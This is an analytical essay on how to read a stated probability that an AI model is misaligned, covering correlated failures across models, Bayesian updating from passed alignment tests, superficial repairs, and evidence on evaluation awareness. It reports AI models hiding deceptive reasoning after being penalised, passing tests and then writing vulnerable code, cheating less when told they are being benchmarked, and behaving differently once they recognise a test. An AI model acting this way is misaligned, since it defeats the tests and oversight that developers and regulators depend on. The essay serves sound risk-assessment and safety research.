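A report of "1%" could mean that a model fails at random on one task in a hundred, or that there is a 1 in 100 chance that it will fail on all of them. A reviewer, a manager and a regulator may agree on the number without knowing which meaning is intended, and their decision depends on the difference.

Suppose a company will use a model for 10,000 tasks after release. An "unreliable" model has a known, independent 1% chance of failing each task. A "suspect" model will either succeed on all 10,000 or fail on all of them, and the company's credence that it will fail is 1%. Suppose also that testing can't reveal which will happen, because any failures would begin only after release. The expected number of failures is 100 for both models. But the unreliable model will fail about 100 times, with a standard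 deviation of about 10, whereas the suspect model will either never fail or fail 10,000 times.

### When the pattern of failures matters

If each failure costs £50 to put right, the expected bill is £5,000 for either model, so a company that cares only about the expected bill has no reason to prefer either. The pattern of failures matters when the harm is not proportional to their number. Suppose the company's staff can correct up to 1,000 failures, but any more would overwhelm them and cause a disaster. The suspect model has a 1% chance of causing one, while the unreliable model is practically certain not to, because 1,000 failures is about 90 standard deviations above its expected number.

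Now suppose a single failure would ruin the company. The chance that the unreliable model completes 10,000 tasks without failing is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴, so it is almost certain to ruin the company. The suspect model still has only a 1% chance of doing so.

| How failures cause harm | Unreliable model | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure costs £50 | Expected cost £5,000 | Expected cost £5,000 |
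| More than 1,000 failures cause a disaster | Practically no chance of disaster | 1% chance of disaster |
| One failure causes ruin | Ruin almost certain | 1% chance of ruin |

The decision analyst Ronald Howard showed in *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988) that the mean of the possible probabilities is enough for a single bet, but not for calculating the probability of a given number of failures in several uses. For two uses, the decision-maker also needs the average of the square of the failure rate, which equals the probability that both uses fail. This is 0.0001 for the unreliable model and 0.01 for the suspect one. Three uses also require the average of the cube, and so on.

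Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, describes a gambler choosing between two casinos. One has fair odds. The other cheats, either in its customers' favour or against them, and he has forgotten which. Suppose he will make 100 even-money bets of £1, and his chance of winning each bet at the crooked casino is either 25% or 75%, with equal probability. He expects to break even at both casinos, but his chance of losing £30 or more is about 0.2% at the fair casino and nearly 50% at the crooked one. His chances of winning £30 or more are the same. He should therefore choose the fair casino if he can't afford to lose £30, but the crooked one if he needs to win £30 to repay a debt that evening. A company that will go bankrupt without a success has a similar reason to take a chance on a model that may be misaligned,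 which is worrying if other people would bear most of the harm.

### The chance of having no fault at all

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have long argued about the same distinction. Some want tests showing that a program's failure rate is below a low limit, while others want evidence that the program has no dangerous faults. *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) compares what each kind of evidence implies about the risk of failure over long use.

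They imagined an airliner type with 400 aircraft that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in total. If a critical program fails on one flight in ten million, the chance of at least one failure over that period is 30%. A million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years make 3 billion trips, so even at one failure per billion trips, the chance of at least one is 95%. A nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system is much easier to certify by its lifetime chance of failure, because it may have to act only 60 times in 30 years. At one failure per thousand uses, its chance of failing at least once is about 6%.

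A 99% probability that the program has no dangerous fault would limit the chance of failure to 1% in all three cases, however long people used it. If *p* is the probability that a program is faulty and *q* is the chance that a faulty program fails on each use, then

P(no failure in *n* uses) = (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The unreliable model has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.01, and the suspect model has *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 1. Each has a 1% chance (*pq*) of failing on a single use. As the number of uses *n* grows, the probability of no failure falls towards 0 for the unreliable model but stays at 99% for the suspect one.

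This gives a developer a reason to ask for a credence about a model's dispositions as well as a measured failure rate. But Bertolino and Strigini think 90% confidence that a program is perfect is plausible only for very simple programs, or for narrow kinds of failure that a proof or rigorous checks have ruled out. Assessors would also need to know how many similar programs had turned out to be fault-free, and they rarely have enough cases. A large AI model is not a simple program, and even an aligned one makes mistakes, so the 99% could at most be the probability that the model lacks a particular dangerous disposition, such as a willingness to sabotage its developers.

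Real models mix the two patterns. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2025 each question at least 30 times and divided their errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. On hard questions, that share was often larger in larger models too, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

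The distinction affects which precautions work. If the unreliable model attempts each task three times and the company goes with the majority, the failure rate drops from 1% to about 0.03%. The same precaution doesn't reduce the risk from the suspect model. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each science question in a benchmark. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Repetition also wouldn't help with a model that always failed on the same 1% of tasks, although its failures would look random to a company that received tasks in a random order. Nor can a company use repetition for actions it can't undo, such as sending a payment.

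These experiments are weak evidence about hidden aims. Most of the tasks had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for them were sound. They worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a capable model on a badly specified objective.

### Twenty models at 1% each

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve 20 models and has a 1% credence that each is misaligned. The expected number of misaligned models is 0.2. If the cases are independent, the probability that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If all 20 depend on one shared fact, such as whether a training method that every developer uses produces hidden aims, that probability is 1%, but if any model is misaligned, all 20 are.

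A regulator should prefer the shared risk if it thinks that one misaligned model could cause a global catastrophe, and independent risks if it thinks that society could cope with one or two misaligned models but not with 20. If the risks are independent, customers of a misaligned model can switch to another that is probably safe. The probability that two or more models are misaligned is then about 1.7%, and the probability that all 20 are is practically zero.

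Insurers face the same problem as the second regulator. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing a million dollars because of an AI failure. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will almost always pay less than $20 million. If all the clients use one model, which fails for all of them or none, the insurer will probably pay nothing but has a 1% chance of owing a billion dollars. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's AI agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once (Tom's Hardware, *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*). The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has given a similar warning about flaws in widely used models (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from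 AI model failures*).

The regulator's situation probably lies between full independence and complete dependence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a common training method has a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, each model has a 10% chance of being misaligned; otherwise, none is. Each model still has a 1% probability of misalignment, but the probability that at least one is misaligned is now about 8.8%. If investigators find that one model is misaligned, the flaw must exist, and the probability for each of the others rises to 10%. With B = 1 and L = 99, keeping each of them in use then has an expected value of −9, so the regulator should suspend all 19. If the cases were independent, finding one misaligned model would not change the probability for the others.

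Howard made the same argument about nuclear power. If one plant in a group fails, we may have to significantly raise our probability that a second will fail, even if our original estimate for each was low. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn engineers that ignorance can make events dependent in this way and that a badly built model can hide the dependence. For example, if two bridges use steel from the same mill and nobody has measured its strength, the collapse of one is a reason to close the other.

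### Where the dependence comes from

Shared weights are the strongest source of dependence between AI systems. A thousand products that run on the same weights contain one model, so they count as one result of the company's methods rather than a thousand independent ones. Different instructions and tools may lead the copies to behave differently, but if the model is disposed to sabotage in some situation, every copy that meets that situation may do so. Models with different weights can still share training data, methods for rewarding good answers, or an earlier model they were both built from. Developers who use the same safety tests will also tend to miss the same problems.

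Direct evidence about misalignment is scarce, but researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both err, they agree more often if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

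Some of this agreement arises because any model is prone to certain wrong answers. To allow for that, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with the rate expected from the other models' answers to that question. These studies make it unsafe to assume that models fail independently just because they have different names and owners, though none shows that hidden aims are correlated in the same way as mistakes about law or science.

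Dependence also weakens the common plan to have one model check another's work. If each fails on one task in a thousand and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one in a million. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, explain why engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two pieces of software this way. Tasks that are difficult for one are often difficult for the other, so the probability that both fail is the product plus a covariance term that measures this overlap and is usually unknown. If a company has a 1% credence that its model is misaligned and uses a copy of the model as the checker, the probability that both are misaligned is 1%, not 0.01%.

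An assessor's doubts about two different systems can be dependent too. Littlewood and Povyakalo consider a complex main system and a backup so simple that it may have no faults. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the main system fails on fewer than one use in 100,000, and 95% confident that the probability of a fault in the backup is below 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives a failure probability of one in ten million. But whatever makes the assessor wrong about one system might also make them wrong about the other. Without assumptions about how the two doubts are related, the highest failure probability consistent with the assessor's statements is about 5%, almost all of which comes from the 5% doubt about each system.

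### What a perfect test would be worth

Suppose the reviewer of a single model has a 5% credence that it is misaligned. With B = 1 and L = 99, deploying it has an expected value of 1 − 5 = −4, so the manager should withhold it, for a value of 0. Now suppose she can first run a test that shows for certain whether the model is misaligned. She then has a 95% chance of deploying an aligned model, for a gain of 1, and a 5% chance of withholding a misaligned one, for a value of 0. This gives an expected value of 0.95, so she should be willing to give up as much as 95% of the benefit of an aligned model to run the test.

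This assumes that the 5% represents ignorance about something already fixed in the weights. Suppose instead that the finished model is aligned, but a random event with a known 5% chance would make it misaligned after release. Deploying it is still worth −4, but a perfect test of the weights would be worth nothing, since it would reveal only what the manager already knows. She should therefore pay for a test in the first case but not in the second, even though the probability and stakes are the same.

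If *p* is below the deployment threshold, a perfect test is worth *p*L, because it might prevent a harmful release. If *p* is above the threshold, the test is worth (1 − *p*)B, because it might allow a release that would not otherwise happen. In the example, its value is 0.495 at a credence of 0.5%, 0.99 at the threshold of 1%, and 0.5 at a credence of 50%. A test is therefore most valuable to a company that is close to indifferent about releasing the model. Existing tests are imperfect, so they are worth less, and how much less depends on how often a misaligned model would pass.

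Howard also showed that learning whether an event will happen is worth at least as much as learning its correct probability. For example, for the reviewer undecided between 0.5% and 3.5%, a study that settled which figure was right would be worth 0.25, while a perfect test of the same model would be worth 0.98.

The line between ignorance and chance depends partly on what investigators can do. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen class uncertainty as ignorance if the person modeling the risk sees a way to reduce it with more data or better theory, and as chance otherwise. By this definition, a company that doesn't know how to examine an AI model's aims should treat its uncertainty about them as chance for now, even though the model's weights are already fixed. The classification would change if researchers developed a useful test, which is a reason to value research as well as testing.

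### Waiting before an irreversible release

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall weights that anyone can download. Economists have studied similar choices about wild land, which a developer can build on later but cannot easily restore. In 1970s work that began with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), they used the term "quasi-option value" for what a decision-maker gains from new information by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

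Suppose the credence in misalignment is 0.5%, so that publishing the weights today is worth +0.5. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit B by a tenth, to 0.9. If the company would learn nothing in that time, publishing next year would be worth 0.995 × 0.9 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.4005, so it should publish now. If it would learn for certain whether the model is misaligned, waiting would be worth 0.995 × 0.9 = 0.8955, because it would publish only an aligned model. The quasi-option value is the difference between these two values, 0.495. Using the threshold formula alone, the company would publish today in either case, because the formula compares publishing now only with never publishing.

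But the company should publish now if waiting a year would eliminate 60% of the benefit, perhaps because patients would go without a useful medical tool. Waiting would then be worth only 0.398. Some harms of delay are also irreversible, such as the death of a patient whom the tool would have saved.

A release that the company can reverse is often better than either option. Suppose the company offers the model only through its own servers, learns during the year whether it is misaligned, and would prevent nine-tenths of the loss by withdrawing a misaligned model. L is then 9.9. At a credence of 0.5%, deploying now is worth 0.995 − 0.005 × 9.9 = 0.9455, more than waiting. At a credence of 5%, the same plan is worth 0.455, less than the 0.855 from waiting a year.

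Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's case for delay relies on information arriving whether or not development goes ahead. Some evidence about AI models arrives this way, for example through better methods for examining their internals. Other evidence comes only from use, and a small release may be the only way to get it.

Aircraft regulators seem to proceed in stages. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014), a thousand or so test flights cannot support a prediction about the hundreds of millions of flights an aircraft type may make. But those flights, together with confidence that the software has no faults, can support a prediction about a small fleet for six months. If nothing goes wrong, those six months support a prediction about a larger fleet for the next six.

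The same reasoning gives a rough guide to expanding a release. Suppose a model had a 5% probability of being misaligned before it completed 10,000 tasks without a failure. If a misaligned model would fail at some constant but unknown rate, the probability that misalignment causes a failure in the next 10,000 tasks is at most about 1.3%. If the company goes straight to another 100,000 tasks, that probability is at most about 3.6%. The assumption of a constant rate suits accidental faults better than hidden aims. A model that behaved well until it had a million users would pass every early stage, and each success would make the company more willing to expand.

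### What the percentage has to come with

These cases are all consistent with the Bayesian view. Myers showed that a single probability can lead to a different decision than a full spread of possible probabilities when trials repeat and utility is not proportional to the number of successes, contrary to an earlier claim that the two always lead to the same decision. But his gambler still maximizes expected utility. A Bayesian can treat the whole afternoon as one gamble and assign a probability and a utility to each possible final score. The company can likewise assign a probability and a utility to each possible number of failures, and will then treat the unreliable and suspect models differently.

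The Bayesian's answer requires much more than one number for each model. In Savage's terms, each state of the world must specify not only whether the model is aligned, but also how often a misaligned model would fail, which other models would fail with it, and what the company could learn before committing itself. A manager with all of this in her head could use it consistently, but she cannot recover it from the percentage if a reviewer sends her only "1%".

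The loss is greater when an estimate passes through several offices. If 20 companies each report a 1% probability to a regulator, the probability that at least one model is misaligned could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on how the cases are related. The regulator can't narrow that range using the reports alone. A complete description of which models might be misaligned together would need 1,048,575 probabilities, which nobody could supply. But the regulator in the example of the hidden flaw needed only three: the probability of the flaw, and the probability of misalignment with and without it. Each company could report the last two for its own model, but the regulator would need to ask all 20 about the same flaw.

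## How far passing tests can lower the probability of misalignment

A developer usually tests a model before anyone puts a percentage on it. Bayes' rule, which follows from the rules of probability, gives the amount by which a test result should change a reviewer's credence. In terms of odds, it is

odds of misalignment after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is misaligned, divided by its probability if the model is aligned. A credence of 2% is the same as odds of 1 to 49.

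Suppose the reviewer starts with a 2% probability that the model is misaligned, and the model passes a test that every aligned model would pass but only 40% of misaligned models would. The likelihood ratio is 0.4, so the odds of misalignment fall to 1 to 122.5, a probability of 0.8%. With B = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1%, so the manager can release the model. If 60% of misaligned models would pass, the probability would fall only to 1.2%, and she should still withhold it.

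The rate at which misaligned models pass a test also determines whether the test is worth running. At a credence of 5%, a perfect test is worth 0.95, and a test that 5% of misaligned models would pass is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.05 × 99 = 0.70. A test that 37% of them would pass is worth nothing, because the probability of misalignment after a pass would still be 1.9%, and the manager would withhold the model whatever the result.

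*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that giving a model apparent opportunities to misbehave can reveal misalignment but can never provide robust evidence of alignment. Under Bayes' rule, if a failure would raise the probability of misalignment, a pass must lower it at least slightly. But Barnett and Thiergart are right that the reduction may be tiny. Its size depends on how often misaligned models would pass, and nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned models to measure that on.

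### A thousand clean tests

Kovařík and colleagues calculate how far passing tests would lower the probability that their coding assistant is misaligned, starting from a prior of 50%. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it never produces vulnerable code. Customers will then use it 10,000 times. An aligned assistant always passes, so the size of the reduction depends on what a misaligned one would do, and the paper works through several possibilities.

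| Behaviour of a misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Average number of vulnerabilities if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes vulnerable code on a random 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Has one failure rate for tests and real use, chosen to do the most harm | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Passes every test, then writes vulnerable code in use | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

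In the first case, a misaligned assistant's chance of passing is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so the odds of misalignment fall from even to about 1 to 23,000. In the last case, both types of assistant are certain to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the company knows no more about the assistant's type than it did before testing.

The middle case assumes that the assistant can't distinguish tests from real use. A higher failure rate would do more harm after release but make release less likely. The rate with the highest expected harm is about one task in a thousand, which gives a misaligned assistant a 37% chance of passing. By Bayes' rule, an assistant that passes then has a 27% probability (0.37/1.37) of being misaligned.

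Kovařík and colleagues call this the optimistic scenario, even though 27% is far above any threshold the company is likely to use. Testing catches most misaligned assistants and limits the harm done by those it misses. If the company ran 10,000 tests, the most harmful rate would drop to about one in 10,000. A misaligned assistant would still pass 37% of the time, so *p*, the probability of misalignment after a pass, would stay at 27%. The loss L would fall because the average number of vulnerabilities would drop from ten to one.

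Kovařík and colleagues warn that a company cannot always make the harm as small as it likes by running more tests. More tests will not achieve this if a misaligned assistant can do harm that testers would not notice, or if it can sometimes be sure that it is in real use. In one version of their model, running more tests does not improve the chance of detection.

The figure of 1 in 23,000 also requires failures on different tests to be independent. Suppose a misaligned assistant has a 1% chance of failing every test and otherwise passes them all, like the suspect model in the earlier example. Its failure rate on any one test is still 1%, but its chance of passing all 1,000 is 99%, so passing them all lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 49.7%. A thousand tests that all probe the same situation may provide little more evidence than one test.

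Real aligned models make mistakes too. If an aligned assistant failed one test in a thousand at random, it would have only a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so a company that rejected every assistant with a failure would reject most of the aligned ones. A single failure in 1,000 tests would be good evidence of alignment, because a misaligned assistant that failed 1% of the time would fail about ten on average. The probability of misalignment would then be about 0.12%.

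### Doubt about the tests

A reviewer will not know which row of the table applies. Suppose she is 90% confident that a misaligned model would fail a random 1% of tests, and gives the other 10% to the possibility that the tests are uninformative, so that a misaligned model would pass them all. The chance that a misaligned model passes *n* tests is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the company runs more tests, but the first does not.

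| Number of clean tests | Probability of misalignment, with no doubt about the tests | Probability of misalignment, with 10% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 26.8% | 30.0% |
| 500 | 0.65% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 9.1% |

After the first few hundred tests, almost all the remaining probability of misalignment comes from the reviewer's doubt that the tests are informative. Passing every test raises that doubt from 10% to 18%, because the model is certain to pass them all if the tests are uninformative and only about 50% likely to if they work.

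The floor matters more when her initial probability of misalignment is higher. If she starts at 50%, she needs to be about 99% sure that the tests are informative before any number of passed tests could bring her below a 1% threshold. If she starts at 2%, she could get below it even if she thought there was an almost 50% chance that the tests were worthless.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the general argument about calculated risks of catastrophe, such as the risk that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

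P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if there is a flaw, the risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues thought the chance of a flaw was probably higher than one in a thousand. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the same scrutiny as those in the leading journals. A paper can also contain a serious error without being retracted.

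The reviewer's 9.1% fits the formula. After the clean results, she is 82% confident that the tests work, which leaves an 18% chance that they don't. The probability of misalignment is 0.004% if the tests work and 50% if they don't, so the overall probability is 0.82 × 0.00004 + 0.18 × 0.5, or about 9%.

Doubt about an argument tends to raise a tiny calculated probability rather than lower it because, as Ord and colleagues argue, almost any alternative is higher. Similarly, doubt would lower an extremely high estimate. It makes little difference to moderate ones. For example, if an argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the probability of misalignment would be 50% if it were, a calculated probability of 2% rises to only 2.05%, but one in a million rises to about one in 2,000.

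Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which may be wrong. For the coding assistant, the calculation of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is easy to check, but the model is weak because it assumes that a misaligned assistant fails at a fixed rate whether or not someone is testing it.

Adding a second kind of test can lower the floor. Suppose the second kind also has a 10% chance of being uninformative. If the two chances are independent, the chance that both kinds are uninformative is 1%, and enough clean results could bring the probability of misalignment down to just under 1%. If the second kind has a 50% chance of being uninformative when the first is, the floor is 4.8%.

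Developers seem to be looking for this kind of independence, but they may find less than they want. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes checking models with fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that search for failures. OpenAI also replays real conversations with new models, but says the models may recognize the artificial setting, which can distort those results too. Because the same problem can make both the replays and the fixed tests uninformative, a reviewer shouldn't treat them as fully independent evidence.

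### Repairs and selection before release

So far the model has stayed the same while the company tested it. But a company that sees a bad result will usually change the model, and the change affects the probability that the released version is misaligned.

Suppose a company tests 10,000 models, of which 1,000 are misaligned. All 9,000 aligned models pass, and so do 50 (5%) of the misaligned ones. If the company discards the 950 models that fail, it releases 9,050 models, of which 0.55% are misaligned. If it instead repairs and releases every failure, but half the repairs remove only the visible sign of the problem, it releases another 475 misaligned models. Then 525 of the 10,000 released models, or 5.3%, are misaligned.

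With B = 1 and L = 99, each release is worth 0.45 on average if the company discards the models that fail the test, and −4.25 if it repairs them. Act-state independence does not hold here, because *p* depends on what the company does with those models. The reviewer therefore cannot calculate *p* from the test without knowing what the company will do with them.

The average also hides a large difference between two groups of models. Those that passed the first time still have a 0.55% probability of being misaligned, while the repaired ones have a 50% probability. Retesting the repaired models with the same test would not help if the repair had removed exactly what the test detects, but a different test that was kept out of the repair process could help. If 5% of the models with superficial repairs would pass it, a pass would lower the probability from 50% to 4.8%, which is still above the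 threshold.

The assumption that half the repairs are superficial is invented, but superficial repairs do happen. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalized its model o3 for showing deceptive reasoning. The model eventually learned to hide the signs of this reasoning but kept the undesirable behaviour.

A company can weaken a test without intending to. Suppose a model fails, and the company retests it up to 20 times, each time after a small change that doesn't affect the model's disposition. If a misaligned model has an independent 5% chance of passing each retest, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. A regulator who started with a 10% probability of misalignment and saw only the final pass might lower it to 0.55%, when the correct figure is 6.7%.

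In these cases the model itself doesn't need to plan anything, since the strategy may belong to whoever selected it. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to emit less during official tests, so an inspector needed to know about the company's choices to interpret a clean result. Sometimes nobody has a strategy. Kovařík and colleagues mention weeds that evolved to look like crops because farmers removed the ones they could recognize. A developer who keeps only the models that pass may likewise end up with models that are good at passing, whatever the reason.

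Besides a model's final results, a regulator therefore needs to know how many versions the company tested, what it did with the failures, and whether it used the same tests to guide its repairs.

### Evidence on how models behave under test

Researchers cannot yet observe how often a misaligned model would pass alignment tests, but they can check whether existing models behave differently when they appear to recognize a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

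Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test. The test measured whether models respected warnings, and the gaps ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real cases.

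A model's belief about what the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed that it was being tested. Infobae reports a success rate of 61% in runs where the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 23% in runs where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were in a test, it made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted their results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

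A reviewer who took these test failures at face value would overestimate how often the models ignore warnings in real use. But OpenAI found that the models with better test scores tended to do better in real use too. A biased test can help a company choose between two models even if it doesn't show that either is below a 1% threshold.

Some results for Anthropic's models point the other way. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on Anthropic's published assessment of that model, cites an experiment in which the company suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results changed little. The model may therefore be somewhat easier to misuse in practice than in tests. But Anthropic offers another explanation, that the model spots misuse partly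 by asking whether a request is a test, which it would also do in real use.

A larger effect appeared in a small outside experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice began the prompt by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% without that statement and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this wording because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments.

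If the two rates for Fable 5.2 held more widely, the strength of the evidence from clean runs would depend heavily on which rate applied. A model that cheats in 34% of runs has a 1.6% chance of completing ten independent runs without cheating, while a model that cheats in 7% has a 48% chance. A reviewer who assumed the 34% rate when the 7% rate applied would treat ten clean runs as about 30 times stronger evidence than they were.

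Improvements in test scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, and also that its outputs mentioned being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models. Some of the improvement could come from Sonnet 5 recognizing tests, though Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason not to assume so.

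Counting how often a model mentions a test is not enough to show how often it recognizes one. Anthropic says in its assessment of Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of tests was significant and not always put into words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public weights and built a simple detector from each model's internal activity. Given one benchmark question and one message from a real user, the detector could tell which was which more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 94% of each model's written answers showed no sign that it recognized a test, and the detector's score barely predicted which answers did. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary messages in style and subject, so the detector may not have been measuring only recognition of a test.

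Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. The evaluator therefore could not tell how far the likelihood ratio was from 1. A reviewer in that position should stay close to her prior. If she reported only "no misalignment found", readers would not learn how uncertain the value of that evidence was.

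Anthropic has started to measure whether recognising a test affects what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of such an effect in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the effect made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

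Without that estimate, the 43% is compatible with almost any conclusion, because the share of tests affected matters less than which tests they are. Suppose the coding assistant again has a 50% prior probability of being misaligned and takes 1,000 tests, 430 of which it would be sure to pass even if misaligned. If a misaligned assistant had a 1% chance of failing each of the other 570, a clean record would still lower the probability of misalignment to 0.3%. But if only the 430 tests bore on the dangerous behaviour, the probability would stay at 50%.

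Models may also get better at recognizing tests with each generation. OpenAI says that newer models can easily tell that some settings are artificial, even though they seemed realistic to older models. A company therefore can't assume that a likelihood ratio estimated on last year's model still holds. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and says it will maintain parallel lines of argument.

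### When shared results bring people together

Bayesians usually answer the worry that people start from different priors by saying that enough shared evidence will bring their beliefs closer together. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a version of this in 1962. If two people agree about which events have zero probability, and both observe the same growing series of results, each should be certain that their predictions about the rest of the series will converge.

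The theorem is about predictions of further test results, and a model's type is not a test result. Suppose two reviewers both start with a 50% probability that a model is misaligned, then see 1,000 clean tests. One is sure that the tests are informative, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance that they are not. Both now put the chance that the next test will reveal a failure at less than one in two million, but the first puts the probability of misalignment at 1 in 23,000 and the second puts it at 9.1%. More clean tests will bring their predictions even closer together, but the second reviewer will stay at 9.1%.

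People who start with different probabilities of misalignment can still reach the same decision if they agree on how informative the tests are. Suppose a developer starts at 0.5% and a regulator at 2%, and both think there is a 10% chance that the tests are uninformative. After enough clean tests, the developer's probability falls to about 0.05% and the regulator's to about 0.2%. The regulator's odds are still about four times the developer's, because both have multiplied their odds by the same ratio. But if the threshold for release is 1%, both would now approve. If both were sure the tests were uninformative, their probabilities would stay at 0.5% and 2%, and only the developer would approve.

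Seeing the same test results can make people disagree more. If the developer and the regulator both start with a 2% probability of misalignment, but the developer has 1% doubt about the tests and the regulator has 60%, a long run of passed tests lowers the developer's probability to 0.02% and the regulator's only to 1.2%. They would now disagree about the release, and running the same tests again would not help. They would need evidence about the tests themselves, such as how often the tests catch planted flaws, and would have to agree on how much weight to give it.

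## How information and losses differ between developers, regulators and the public

A developer and a regulator who agree on the probability that a model is misaligned can still disagree about releasing it, because their gains and losses differ. Suppose both put the probability at 0.5%. The developer would gain B = 1 from deploying an aligned model and lose L = 99 from deploying a misaligned one, so its deployment threshold is 1%. The regulator acts for the public, which would gain 5 from an aligned model and lose 9,995 from a misaligned one. The public's gain is larger than the developer's because customers get more out of the product than they pay for it. The public's threshold is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. The expected value of deploying is +0.5 for the developer and −45 for the public, so the developer wants to release the model and the regulator should refuse. They will disagree at any shared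 probability between 0.05% and 1%, however much they both know about the model.

### Why the stakes differ

If a misaligned model does 9,995 of harm and the developer's assets are worth 99, the developer goes bankrupt and the victims bear the remaining 9,896. If the harm were ten times larger, the public's threshold would drop to about 0.005%, but the developer's would still be 1% because it can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance could close this gap. At a credence of 0.5%, a fair premium for the uncovered 9,896 would be about 49, far more than the developer could earn from the release. But insurers are reluctant to cover AI failures that could hit many clients at once.

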